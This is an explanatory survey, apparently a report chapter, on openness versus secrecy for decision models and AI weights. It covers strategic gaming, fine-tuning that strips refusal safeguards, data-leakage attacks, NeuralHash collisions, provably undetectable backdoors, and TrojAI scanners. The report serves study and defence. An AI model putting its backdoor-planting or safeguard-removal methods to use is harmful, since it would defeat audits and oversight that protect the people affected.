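Hardt and colleagues model this as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule f, which gives +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. The Contestant, whose true features are x, can change them to y at a cost c(x, y), and chooses the y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y). Moving from rejection to acceptance raises f by 2, so the Contestant does it only if the change costs less than 2. The Jury wants to classify people correctly by their original features, and it can anticipate the gaming when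 it chooses f.

Suppose the insurer scores how well each claim is documented, and a claim deserves payment if it would score above 50 without padding. A paid claim is worth 2 to a clinic and each point of padding costs it 0.1, so clinics will add anything short of 20 points. If the insurer publishes a threshold of 50, it will pay every claim that started above 30. If it publishes a threshold of 70, it will pay only the deserving claims, those that started above 50, but a deserving claim at 55 will then need 15 points of useless paperwork.

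This works because the example has a simple cost structure. Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods for a class of cost functions that includes their school example, where the cost is the price of the extra books. On spam data from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, their approach beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and the assumed costs had significant errors. But they proved that for cost functions in general, even coming close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method can do it unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that, under a similar assumption, no efficient method can find even a locally optimal rule, one that no small adjustment would improve.

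Hardt and colleagues argue against hiding the rule because "secrecy is not a robust solution to the problem". A rule can leak, and outsiders can often infer it from decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when people infer the rule slightly wrong. In the insurer example, where the threshold is 70, a clinic with a deserving claim at 55 might guess 65, add ten points and be refused. Another clinic with the same score might guess 80, decide that 25 points are not worth adding, and also be refused. Both claims would have succeeded under a published rule.

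Ghalme and colleagues call the resulting loss of accuracy the "price of opacity". If f is the real rule and g is people's estimate of it, the price is

err(f, g) − err(f, f)

where the first term is the rule's error rate when people respond to their estimate and the second is its error rate when they respond to the rule itself. They measured it on 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, an American lending site, by simulating how applicants would respond. The price was about nine percentage points when each applicant had seen few earlier decisions, and still about four when each had seen 4,096. With few examples to learn from, roughly half of the qualified applicants who would have succeeded under a published rule were refused. People with few social contacts had less to learn from and so were at greater risk. One simulated applicant would have got the loan with her true details, but most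 of her contacts had been refused, so she changed her application and lost it.

These results compare a published rule with one kind of secret rule. The lender in the study had already raised its threshold to allow for gaming by people who know the rule, and then hid the rule from them. In other cases, secrecy can improve accuracy. The finding is therefore a warning to organisations that combine these two protections, but it does not prove that every secret rule would work better if published.

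*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for repeated decisions. In its model, people cannot see the current rule, so they respond to a weighted average of past ones, as students might with earlier admission cutoffs. γ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how long they remember old rules. In some settings, hiding the rule multiplies the worst-case number of mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), which is ten when γ is 0.9. The proof shows that secrecy can backfire, but it covers only the worst case and doesn't establish how often this happens.

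Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that governments and companies overstate the danger of gaming when they use it as a blanket reason for secrecy. A rule is open to harmful gaming only if it relies on a loose proxy for what the decision-maker cares about and people can easily change that proxy. Few people can alter the records a system uses, so most would have to change their behaviour, and that change may do no harm. A borrower who pays off debts to improve a credit score has become a better risk, and someone the system had misjudged may only be correcting its error. Complicated models are also harder to game, because a person can't easily tell which change would help.

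Cofone and Strandburg add that disclosure can be partial, and that the decision-maker often controls how easy a rule is to game. Basing a rule on better evidence costs money, while secrecy costs the organisation little and may hide its mistakes. The insurer could safely publish that it requires a positive laboratory test, because a clinic cannot easily fake one. Its limit on unreviewed bills is easy to game, but it could apply a limit to each patient's monthly total and publish that rule instead. The argument for secrecy is stronger where people can easily change their behaviour and the decision-maker has no better evidence, as may be true of some rules for detecting fraud.

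### Removing safeguards

With chatbots and other general-purpose models, the attacker may want to use the model rather than fool it. As the previous section described, a little fine-tuning can undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can also undo techniques meant to make open models resist such tampering. Anyone with the weights can switch off filters that run alongside the model.

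*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that fine-tuning can remove safeguards from closed models too. It cites an attack that worked on both Llama-2, whose weights are public, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's interface. Restricting publication therefore does not prevent such attacks if the developer sells fine-tuning. But the developer of a closed model can monitor how customers use the service, cut them off, or stop offering it, none of which is possible after the weights are published.

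Researchers are trying to build safeguards so deeply into a model that removing them would take almost as much work as training a new one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes this work as promising but not yet robust. It also mentions models that run only after an authorised decryption step, an approach nobody has demonstrated at the scale of the largest systems.

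Zingg and colleagues report that leaving hazardous material out of the training data is one of the few safeguards that survive publication. Fine-tuning cannot raise a model's abilities without limit, so adding an ability the model never acquired is harder than restoring one it has only learned to withhold. A user can still supply some of the missing knowledge in a prompt. They therefore say that, before publishing a model, developers may need to measure the worst it can do after hostile fine-tuning.

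Publishing a model can also make closed models easier to attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that attackers may use open models to find flaws in similar closed ones, where monitoring makes searching directly harder.

### Leaking training data

Hintersdorf and colleagues describe three ways a model can leak its training data. A language model may repeat memorised text, such as a social security number. A model inversion attack reconstructs what the training data looked like, for example by generating a face that a face-recognition model confidently identifies as a particular person. A membership inference attack tests whether a given record was in the training data. If a hospital trained its model only on cancer patients, learning that someone's record was in the training data reveals that the person has or had cancer.

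Inversion attacks usually assume full access to the weights. For membership inference, the evidence on how much the weights help is mixed. Hintersdorf and colleagues argue that access to the weights makes the attack more feasible because the attacker can see the activations for every input. Zingg and colleagues, who reviewed more recent work on language models, report that attacks on open models are only marginally stronger than attacks on closed ones. Membership inference is generally weak against large general-purpose models and stronger against models fine-tuned on a smaller set of data. A model fine-tuned on patients' records would therefore be at greater risk, whether or not its weights were public.

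Before publishing a model, developers can make it less likely to leak training data by removing duplicate records, which reduces memorisation, or by stripping out names and numbers, though they will miss some. They can also use differential privacy, which guarantees a mathematical limit on how much any one record can influence the model, but it takes a lot of computation and makes a language model's answers noticeably worse. If they discover a leak after publication, they cannot filter the outputs of copies that other people run.

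The same attacks can help the people whose data a developer used. Hintersdorf and colleagues point out that an artist or patient could use membership inference as evidence that a company trained a model on their work or records without permission.

### What defenders gain

Developers already have their own weights, so they can use gradients to improve a model without publishing it. Goodfellow and colleagues cut a network's error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9% through adversarial training, while training on random noise hardly helped. Publication adds testing by people who don't work for the developer.

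Testing published models has been valuable. Djilani and colleagues could compare nine hardened classifiers because their makers had published them. The model that ranked second against attackers who had the weights was weaker than several lower-ranked models against many transfer attacks. It combined a hardened model with an ordinary one, and the researchers suspect that examples made on ordinary surrogates fooled the ordinary model. Zingg and colleagues credit research on open weights with much of what is known about the vulnerabilities of language models, including closed ones.

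In ordinary software, finding a flaw usually leads to a small patch that makes each user who installs it safer. Zingg and colleagues argue that this does not hold for published language models. Quick repairs such as further fine-tuning are unreliable and sometimes only hide the fault, while retraining from scratch is expensive. Even a perfect repair would not stop someone who uses a model to plan an attack on others, because they have no reason to install an update that makes it refuse, and the developer cannot recall their copy. Zingg and colleagues therefore conclude that, for now, publishing a language model's weights favours the attacker when the danger is misuse.

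The balance is different for a model that its owner uses to make decisions. If the insurer published its weights and a reviewer found a serious flaw, the insurer could retrain the model and switch to the new version the day it was ready. The old model would then no longer decide what gets approved, but a clinic with a copy could still use it as a surrogate for attacks on the new one. It would probably be a good surrogate if the insurer had kept the same design and training data.

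## What happened when deployed systems were opened or extracted?

Laboratory attacks show what someone could do with a published model, but not whether anyone does it. Four systems whose workings reached outsiders provide some evidence. X (formerly Twitter) and World, which scans people's irises to give them a digital identity, chose what to publish. Journalists obtained a welfare-fraud model from Rotterdam under freedom-of-information law, and a programmer extracted Apple's image-matching model from the company's software.

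### X's "For You" feed

In 2023, Twitter published part of the code behind its For You feed, which shows each user a ranked selection of posts, many from accounts the user does not follow. In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, Messing saw no sign that the code was inauthentic but described it as highly redacted. It lacked key parameters and the model weights.

Outsiders could read Twitter's ranking formula but could not tell how it affected the feed. The Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out that the formula multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. The effect on how many people saw those posts could be smaller or larger, and only Twitter could measure it. Many readers seized on the label "author_is_republican", but Fortune (2023) reported that the code did not indicate how the company used it. Gregor Wiedemann, quoted in the Leibniz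 Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, later took the early code as evidence of preferences that could have influenced users' feeds, but the published files could not show whether they had.

Musk had promised regular updates, but X never updated the 2023 code. In January 2026 X published the code of a new system, which ranks posts with a model similar to a large language model. This release contained less than the old one in some respects. According to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), X removed the numbers that set how much each kind of reaction counts, "for security reasons". It also left out the trained model and information about the training data. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a researcher who simulates social networks, said the release did not include enough to reproduce the feed. The release notes in xAI's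 *x-algorithm* (2026) describe a pre-trained model and a pipeline that outsiders could run, both added in May. X still kept the weights of the live model secret.

On 15 July 2026 Musk promised to publish X's entire codebase "with no exceptions" after a review for security flaws. Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, reports that Musk also promised to invite outside reviewers to confirm that X was running the published code.

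#### What the August release contained

On 13 August X published the code that trains and runs its ranking model, Phoenix, along with many of its filters and the missing ranking numbers. News reports often call these numbers "weights", but they are different from the weights of a model. Phoenix has learned weights, which it uses to predict how likely a particular user is to like, share or report a post. X's staff then set a short list of ranking coefficients that turn the predictions into a score:

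score = c₁p₁ + c₂p₂ + … + cₙpₙ

Here each p is the predicted probability of one reaction, and each c is that reaction's coefficient. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists the main coefficients.

| Predicted reaction | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Copying the link to share it | 20 |
| Replying, quoting or sending by private message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
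| Liking | 0.5 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Choosing "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

The coefficients multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of what people have done. X added a correction explaining this the next day, after some readers had divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Users report posts less than a thousandth as often as they like them. Suppose Phoenix gives a user a 4% chance of liking a post and a 0.003% chance of reporting it. The predicted like adds 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02 to the score, and the predicted report subtracts 234 × 0.00003, or about 0.007, which cancels about a third of what the like added.

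The code also helps explain why an author's audience can suddenly shrink. After the main calculation, X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75. It also lowers the score of each further post by the same author, so no single account fills the feed. Some safety labels, including certain ones for spam and sexual content, stop X from recommending a post to strangers but leave it visible to the author's followers. The author still sees the post and gets reactions from regular readers, so nothing looks wrong. X began testing a tool that lets some users download a summary of the labels on their own accounts and posts.

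#### What X held back

The anonymous guide *What's missing* lists what the August release left out. The main omission was the live weights of Phoenix. X also withheld some rule files, the auction that places advertisements, and the code that builds each user's action history. It blanked out several of the cutoffs for how severe a violation must be before a filter acts.

A reviewer can therefore see that a predicted reply counts ten times as much as a predicted like, but cannot check whether Phoenix predicts fewer replies for one party's posts than for another's. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, raised a similar objection to the January release, saying that more of the decisions now happen inside neural networks, where even the company's own engineers may not understand them. Other researchers wanted the training data because a model trained on biased data may remain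 biased whatever the surrounding code does.

Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, helped with the release at the company's invitation. In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, Tang (2026) writes that publishing the running weights on their own could create risks of fraud and would not establish which system X had released. Tang does not describe the fraud, but a spammer with the weights could presumably test drafts in private. The second objection holds even if no one misuses the files, and it also applies to the insurer's model. Tang proposes a remedy based on digital fingerprints and sealed hardware, which a later section covers.

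The outside check that Musk promised would address the second objection. On 25 July Musk repeated that the code would face a third-party audit the following month, but IT之家's *马斯克推动X全面开源，称“完全透明才能赢得信任* (2026) noted that X had not named an auditor or explained the process. Pensler, in *Auf GitHub*, reports that some unnamed researchers saw the code before its release, but early access alone would not show that it matches what runs on the servers, and no outside reviewer appears to have publicly confirmed a match. The promise to publish everything also remains unfulfilled, since the August release covered only part of the feed.

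Events in Brazil show why a single check would not be enough. Morales (2026) reported in *X Changes Brazil Election Algorithm, and the US Calls It Censorship* that, in the same month, X changed its recommender there to comply with a rule of the country's electoral court. According to Jornal de Brasília's *Após descumprir regra, X atualiza algoritmo para impedir que perfil de candidato* (2026), X had first broken the rule, and the update was meant to stop X from recommending a candidate's profile. A reviewer who had approved the feed at the start of August would have had to review it again before the end of the month.

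#### What gamers gained

People began publishing advice on gaming the feed almost as soon as the code appeared. After the January release, one post with more than 350,000 views told users that X would reward conversation, and another claimed video was the answer. Thickstun said nobody could draw such conclusions from what X had published. After the August release, *X Opens Algorithm* (Houghton, 2026) advised musicians and marketers on video, reply chains and link penalties. In Antipov's list, a predicted click on an outside link has a small positive coefficient of 0.2, so any penalty for links must come from another part of the system.

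The coefficients are of limited use without the live model. A marketer now knows that copied links count heavily, but still has to guess which posts' links Phoenix predicts people will copy. X has also made it harder to suppress a post through coordinated reports. A report affects ranking only if the person reporting saw the post in their home feed, so a group that organizes in a chat to report a post should have little effect.

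The harm documented so far is bad advice. The press coverage came within about two weeks of the August release, too early to tell whether spammers had benefited. However, in August X published the same kind of numbers it had withheld in January for security reasons. This suggests either that the danger was smaller than X first thought or that X came to think the benefit was worth the risk.

### World's Orb

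World's Orb device photographs a person's irises and converts them into a code used to check that nobody signs up twice. World, then called Worldcoin, had already published details of the hardware and its iris-recognition software. In March 2024 it published the code for the Orb's main application. This let outsiders read the function that handles a sign-up, from taking the pictures to sending the encrypted data, as Biometric Update's *Worldcoin makes core components of iris biometric imaging software open source* describes. World also published some of the code for the chip that holds the device's private signing key.

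World removed the code for fraud checks from the public version of the Orb's software, according to Blockworks' *Worldcoin continues gradual open sourcing by sharing Orb core code*. This was presumably because someone who knew how the Orb detects a fake eye could build a better fake. World also had not yet published its phone app or the service that checks whether a person is new. For programs that contain sensitive code, its developers keep a separate public copy, and they said they planned to reduce the need for such copies over time.

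But fraud checks are also central to World's claim that each identity belongs to one real person. An Orb engineer had told a Blockworks journalist that the device would accept someone wearing another person's severed face, though the team had not tested this. Readers of the public code could not check whether the engineer was right.

Trail of Bits, a security firm, reviewed the Orb's software for Tools for Humanity, the company that develops it. Biometric Update's *Worldcoin security audit shows safe biometrics handling, limited data collection* reports that three researchers put in a total of six weeks of work. They assessed four claims that Tools for Humanity had given them:

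- with the default settings, the Orb collects no personally identifiable information except the iris code;
- if a user agrees to share more, the Orb handles that data securely;
- the Orb takes no sensitive data from the user's phone;
- the Orb handles the iris code securely.

The reviewers described four possible lines of attack and raised some unconfirmed concerns, which led the developers to change some code. They found no vulnerability that an attacker could directly exploit to defeat the four claims.

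This result is useful to people worried about the privacy of their iris scans, but it does not show how often the Orb enrols the same person twice or accepts a fake. None of the claims concerned fraud or the accuracy of the iris model, so the review was not a white-box audit in the sense of testing the model's behaviour from its weights. It followed questions from privacy regulators in several countries, including Spain, which had temporarily blocked World's data collection in early March 2024. When the report came out, Biometric Update noted that it was not yet clear whether the findings would satisfy the regulators.

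The accounts of the release do not document any attack that relied on the published code. But World withheld its fraud checks, the code most useful to a fraudster, so the lack of documented attacks is weak evidence of what would have happened if it had published them too.

### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to help decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports and the magazine *WIRED* examined the model in *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023). The city gave them the code and the trained model after they invoked freedom-of-information law, and they also obtained the training data. The model combined 500 decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions, to calculate a risk score from 315 facts about a person. It was trained on the records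 of 12,707 people the city had already investigated.

This was far more than outsiders usually get. The journalists had asked authorities across Europe for similar material, and most refused, often arguing that disclosure would help people cheat.

With the model on their own computers, the journalists could change one fact about a person, keep the others fixed and see how the score moved. They found that the model gave higher scores to women, parents and people who did not speak fluent Dutch, among others. Experts who looked at the city's test results told the journalists that the model did little better than picking people at random.

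Some of the faults were visible only in the code and data. The program converted certain caseworker comments about a person into a yes or no, depending on whether the caseworker had written anything, so a compliment and a complaint could have the same effect on the score. Someone with black-box access might have seen that the field mattered, but would have struggled to explain why.

The release was of almost no use to potential cheats, because Rotterdam had stopped using the model in 2021 after criticism from the city's audit office. The greater risk was to the people in the training data, whose private lives the records described in detail. No misuse of those records is publicly known, but giving the journalists access meant trusting them to protect the data. The case is strong evidence that full access helps reviewers, but it tells us very little about the danger of opening a fraud model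 that is still in use.

### Apple's NeuralHash

In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to detect known images of child sexual abuse among photographs that users uploaded to iCloud. The plan relied on NeuralHash, a neural network that turns an image into a 96-bit number called a perceptual hash. Unlike a cryptographic hash, which changes completely if one pixel changes, a perceptual hash should stay the same when someone resizes or compresses a picture. The user's device would compute the hash, and a cryptographic protocol would compare it with a secret list of hashes of known illegal images. If an account reached about 30 matches, Apple's staff would review the matches.

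Apple described the system in public documents but did not publish the network's weights. It couldn't keep them entirely secret, however, because the network had to run on users' devices. Within two weeks of the announcement, a programmer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar found a version of NeuralHash in an existing release of the iPhone's operating system, extracted it and posted a way for others to run it, though the list of hashes stayed secret.

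Within a day, the researcher Cory Cornelius produced a collision, meaning two different images with the same hash. One showed a dog and the other looked like grey noise. Others soon made collisions that looked more like ordinary pictures. Someone searched ImageNet, a public collection of more than a million images, and found two pairs of different photographs that happened to share a hash.

Apple had estimated that the chance of wrongly flagging an account was less than one in a trillion per year. A couple of accidental matches among more than a million images do not contradict that estimate, because an account would need about 30 matches to be flagged. But the estimate covered only accidental collisions, and someone who makes collisions on purpose can make 30 as easily as one. Apple replied that the extracted version was not the final one and that an attacker would not know the hashes on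 the list. It also said that a second, secret hash on its servers would catch deliberate collisions before anyone reviewed the images, but outsiders could not test that hash.

Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues studied the extracted network in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2022). With its weights and gradients, they could create collisions and slightly change an image so that its hash no longer matched. Some simple edits made without knowledge of the network also changed the hash. They also found that a hash reveals some information about what its image shows.

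The attack is well documented, but the harms critics feared never happened because Apple never switched the system on. They had worried that someone could plant innocent-looking images to get another person investigated, and that offenders could evade detection. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022.

### Checking a secret hash list

Many critics worried less about the network than about the list of images. A government could press Apple to add political images to it, and users could not tell. Publishing the list would let outsiders check it but also help offenders find out which of their images were on it.

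To get around this, *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) proposes cryptographic protocols that let the public check three things while the list stays secret.

Outside groups can certify the list. If child-protection organizations in several countries each inspect the material and approve it, the service can prove to users that it is using the list they approved. A government that wanted to add a political image would have to get it past all the groups whose approval the system requires.

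The service can also prove that a particular lawful image is not on the list. Protesters who suspect that the list contains a well-known photograph of their movement can ask about that photograph and verify the answer, without learning anything about the other entries.

Finally, users can learn, through a delayed notice, if the service wrongly matched something of theirs and so revealed it to the company's staff. Without such a rule, a company could make many false matches and the people affected would never find out.

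Scheffler and colleagues designed these protocols to work with existing systems for private matching, and do not claim that they solve the whole problem. Users still have to trust the certifying groups, and a proof about one photograph helps only if someone thinks to ask about it. The protocols also do not make the perceptual hash more reliable, so deliberate collisions remain possible. But they sometimes make it possible to answer a reviewer's questions about a secret list without publishing it. The zero-knowledge proofs in later sections aim to do something similar for secret models.

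### Comparing the releases

| System | What outside reviewers still lacked | Documented gain to attackers or gamers | Harm that people feared |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Live model weights and proof of what runs | Promotion tips of doubtful value | Spam and fraud |
| Orb | Code for fraud checks | None known | Fake or duplicate identities |
| Rotterdam | Little, for the questions the journalists asked | None known | Cheating by welfare recipients |
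| NeuralHash | The hash list and the second hash | Collisions and evasion in tests | False accusations and undetected abuse images |

In three of the four cases, the organisation withheld the part that reviewers most needed. This is probably because the withheld parts made the hardest decisions, such as whether an eye is real or whether a post reaches strangers, which are the decisions people most want to cheat and most want checked. Reviewers can still answer other questions from a partial release, as the Orb review did for privacy, but the number of lines of code a company publishes is a poor measure of how much outsiders can verify.

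The lack of documented harm is weaker evidence for openness than it may seem, because successful fraudsters rarely publish their methods and none of these cases involved the full release of a system that was still making decisions. When researchers obtained the complete NeuralHash network, they had a working attack within a day.

The Rotterdam case suggests a compromise of opening a model after its owner has retired it. Reviewers could then examine everything, and nobody could exploit the model's faults to win a payment. But the people it had treated unfairly would learn of the unfairness late, and attackers could still use the model as a surrogate to plan attacks on a similar successor.

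## Can a reviewer who holds the weights find a hidden backdoor?

A reviewer who holds the weights can often find a hidden backdoor, but cannot count on it. Scanners, some of which examine the weights, find many of the backdoors that researchers plant in test models. But for certain kinds of model, cryptographers have proved that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find, even a test that reads every weight. The implications for a reviewer depend on the definition of "undetectable" used in these proofs and the models they cover.

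### The guessing game

Most later work builds on a definition from Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. It involves three procedures. An honest training method, Train, turns data into a classifier. A dishonest one, Backdoor, produces a classifier h together with a secret key. The third, Activate, uses the key to turn an input x into a nearby input x′ that gets the opposite answer:

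h(x′) = −h(x), with D(x, x′) ≤ γ

The two possible answers are +1 and −1, D measures distance as before, and γ is a small limit. This backdoor is more powerful than the contractor's in the first section, which approved any claim containing one reference number, because the owner of the key can take almost any claim, change it slightly and reverse the decision.

Detection is a guessing game. A tester receives a model that came from either Train or Backdoor and must say which. The tester may know exactly how both methods work, but does not have the key. The tester's advantage is

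advantage = P(flags a backdoored model) − P(flags an honest model)

which is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. A tester who flags 60% of backdoored models and 58% of honest ones has an advantage of 0.02. If a coin toss decides which model the tester receives, this tester guesses right 51% of the time.

A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient tester has a negligible advantage. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a number that sets the level of security, as key length does for a cipher. An advantage is negligible if, for every fixed k, it eventually falls below 1/nᵏ as n grows.

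The definition of undetectability has a black-box version and a white-box version, depending on the tester's access. Both are forms of computational undetectability because they limit the tester's computing time. Statistical undetectability drops that limit and requires the distributions of backdoored and clean models to be so similar that even a tester with unlimited computing power could tell them apart hardly better than by guessing.

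Every version of the detection game compares the backdoored model with models from a particular honest training method. If honest models look strange, a backdoored model can look equally strange and still go undetected. The backdoored model must also be about as accurate as an honest one on ordinary data, because otherwise a simple accuracy test would expose it.

### Any classifier can hide a backdoor from queries

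The first theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues shows that, whatever the training method, a trainer can put a backdoor into any classifier that no efficient tester with black-box access will detect. The theorem needs only the mild assumption that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them.

The proof relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. Without the key, finding even one input on which the backdoored and original models disagree would be as hard as forging a signature, so more queries don't help. The backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that seeing many altered inputs doesn't help someone without the key make new ones.

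White-box access helps. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that someone who inspects the network may be able to detect a backdoor. Even then, the reviewer could not find an input that triggers it. The insurer's reviewer would probably not need one, since an unexplained mechanism is reason enough to reject a claims model.

A backdoor can survive even if the reviewer trains the model a little further. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any neural network has an equivalent of similar size that gives the same outputs but does not change under gradient descent, the standard training method. A reviewer with the weights would at least notice that the training had not changed them.

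### Some backdoors survive inspection of the weights

The white-box theorems in the 2022 paper cover much simpler models. One concerns random Fourier features, a method that passes the input through a layer of random weights and cosine functions and trains only the final layer. The other concerns networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, which output zero whenever their total input is negative. Quanta Magazine (2023) described the focus on relatively simple models as a trade-off for mathematical rigour.

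No efficient tester can detect the backdoor in the Fourier models, even with the architecture, the weights and the training data. This result assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same kind of assumption. The ReLU result assumes that it is hard to find a sparse pattern hidden in noisy data, a problem called sparse PCA.

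The owner of a Fourier backdoor needs to change only about d^ε of an input's d values, where ε can be any fixed number above zero. If d is 10,000 and ε is 0.25, that is about ten values, ignoring constants. Goldwasser and colleagues compare this with a distance of roughly √d, or 100 in this example, for adversarial examples that arise without a backdoor.

In these models, the trainer uses genuine data and the agreed training method, and tampers only with the random numbers that start the training. The training data was often the best evidence in the auditing games described earlier, but here a reviewer would find nothing wrong with it. A proof that the developer followed the agreed training procedure would not rule out the backdoor either, unless it also covered the random numbers.

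Anyone who sees a single input before and after the Fourier backdoor's change is applied can reuse that change on other inputs. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) points out that this could also expose the backdoor's owner, because the same change would keep appearing in unrelated inputs. An insurer that keeps its claims might notice the pattern even though inspecting the model reveals nothing. The implementation was checked only with fixed statistical tests, not against a tester who chooses each query based on earlier answers.

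The other weakness is that the 2022 theorem proves the backdoor is hidden, but not that its owner can do anything an ordinary attacker can't. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that people without the key can efficiently make stronger adversarial examples for these models than the backdoor provides.

#### Deep networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to deep networks trained by any method, provided that honest developers also obfuscate their models before release. Obfuscating a model means rewriting it so that it gives the same outputs but is very hard to understand, which a developer might do to protect trade secrets or training data. The theorem assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability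 obfuscation, a powerful kind of obfuscation. A version for language models also assumes a way of hiding messages in ordinary-looking text.

That condition limits the result considerably. Goldwasser and colleagues had warned that obfuscating a backdoored model would not be enough to make it look like an ordinary one. Kalavasis and colleagues compare the backdoored model with honest models that are also obfuscated. A reviewer can avoid the problem by refusing obfuscated models, although some developers would then lose a way to protect their secrets. The threat is also remote for now. Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider this kind of obfuscation far too inefficient for practical use.

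Bogdanov and colleagues need no obfuscation, but their deep networks must meet three other conditions:

- the first layer consists of fixed random weights that compress the input, for example from 10,000 numbers to 100;
- in the remaining layers, small changes cannot produce very large ones, and large changes cannot almost vanish;
- the inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, as pixel values are.

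Their result is statistical, so it holds even against testers with unlimited computing power. If the first layer turns n numbers into m, no tester's advantage exceeds roughly √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For 10,000 numbers compressed to 100, this limit is 0.1, and the best tester would guess right about 55% of the time. That advantage is small but not negligible under the strict 2022 definition. Bogdanov and colleagues also show that a simple, fast test comes close to the limit.

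The guarantee is weak for small networks. In a demonstration on pictures of clothing, the first layer compressed 784 pixels to 256 numbers, and the same formula gives 0.57 for those sizes. Bogdanov and colleagues leave the exact figure for such cases to future work.

Unlike the earlier backdoors, this one also lets its owner turn any input into a distant one that gets almost the same output, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. If the insurer used such a network to spot duplicate scans, the owner could make two quite different scans look like duplicates. Assuming certain lattice problems are hard, nobody else can efficiently find even one comparable pair.

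In experiments on single layers with 100 inputs, the planted pairs had outputs less than a billionth apart. The closest pairs that three search methods found had outputs 0.03 to 0.13 apart. These backdoors were stronger than the theorem allows for, and it is an open question whether an efficient test could detect them.

| Result | Models covered | Tester's access | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
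| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022 | Any classifier | Black-box | One-way functions |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, 2022 | Random Fourier features; random ReLU networks with one hidden layer | White-box | Hard lattice problems; hard sparse PCA |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Deep networks that honest developers also obfuscate | White-box | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a random, compressing first layer and the other limits above | White-box | None for hiding the backdoor; hard lattice problems for keeping others from matching it |

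Researchers have begun to study more ordinary models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), which Bogdanov and colleagues cite, gives a computational result, based on sparse PCA, for already-trained image classifiers.

### What this means for robustness audits

Suppose the insurer's contractor uses a training method that always produces perfectly robust models, in which no small change to a claim alters the decision. If the method has an undetectable backdoor, the contractor can deliver a model that looks the same but in which some small change to any claim alters the decision. An audit that passed the robust model and failed the other would be able to tell them apart, which the theorem rules out for any efficient audit. Goldwasser and colleagues note that the argument also applies to robust training methods nobody has invented yet.

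Requiring a certificate of robustness would not help a reviewer separate honest models from backdoored ones. A reliable certification test must reject the backdoored model, but since no efficient test can tell the two models apart, it would also reject the honest one almost every time.

The argument applies most broadly to black-box audits, because the first theorem covers every classifier. For white-box audits, it applies only where someone has proved that a white-box undetectable backdoor exists. It also matters little in practice for random Fourier features. The efficient attacks that outdo the backdoor must also work on honest models, because otherwise they could be used to tell honest models from backdoored ones. The honest models were therefore already not robust at that distance.

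Ordinary robustness tests still help estimate the risk from outsiders. If the strongest known attack fools a model on a quarter of images, that figure is a fair measure of what an attacker without the key can do. It does not measure what the trainer can do, so it is weak evidence when the reviewer has reason to distrust the trainer.

### What scanners find in practice

The largest public effort to detect backdoors was TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. It started in 2020 and focused on already trained models, because many organisations get models from suppliers and never see the training data. Research teams submitted detectors, and independent evaluators ran them on models the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches.

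Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the reviewer has a set of similar models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion works backwards from the bad behaviour to find an input that produces it. It needs far more computation but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew.

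The executive summary ranks these methods but gives no overall hit rate or false-alarm rate. It explains that false alarms are hard to define because models that nobody has tampered with can still learn "natural trojans", which are shortcuts in the training data such as linking cows with grass. An attacker may be able to exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger. A scanner that flags the model has therefore found a real weakness, even though the developer may have done nothing wrong.

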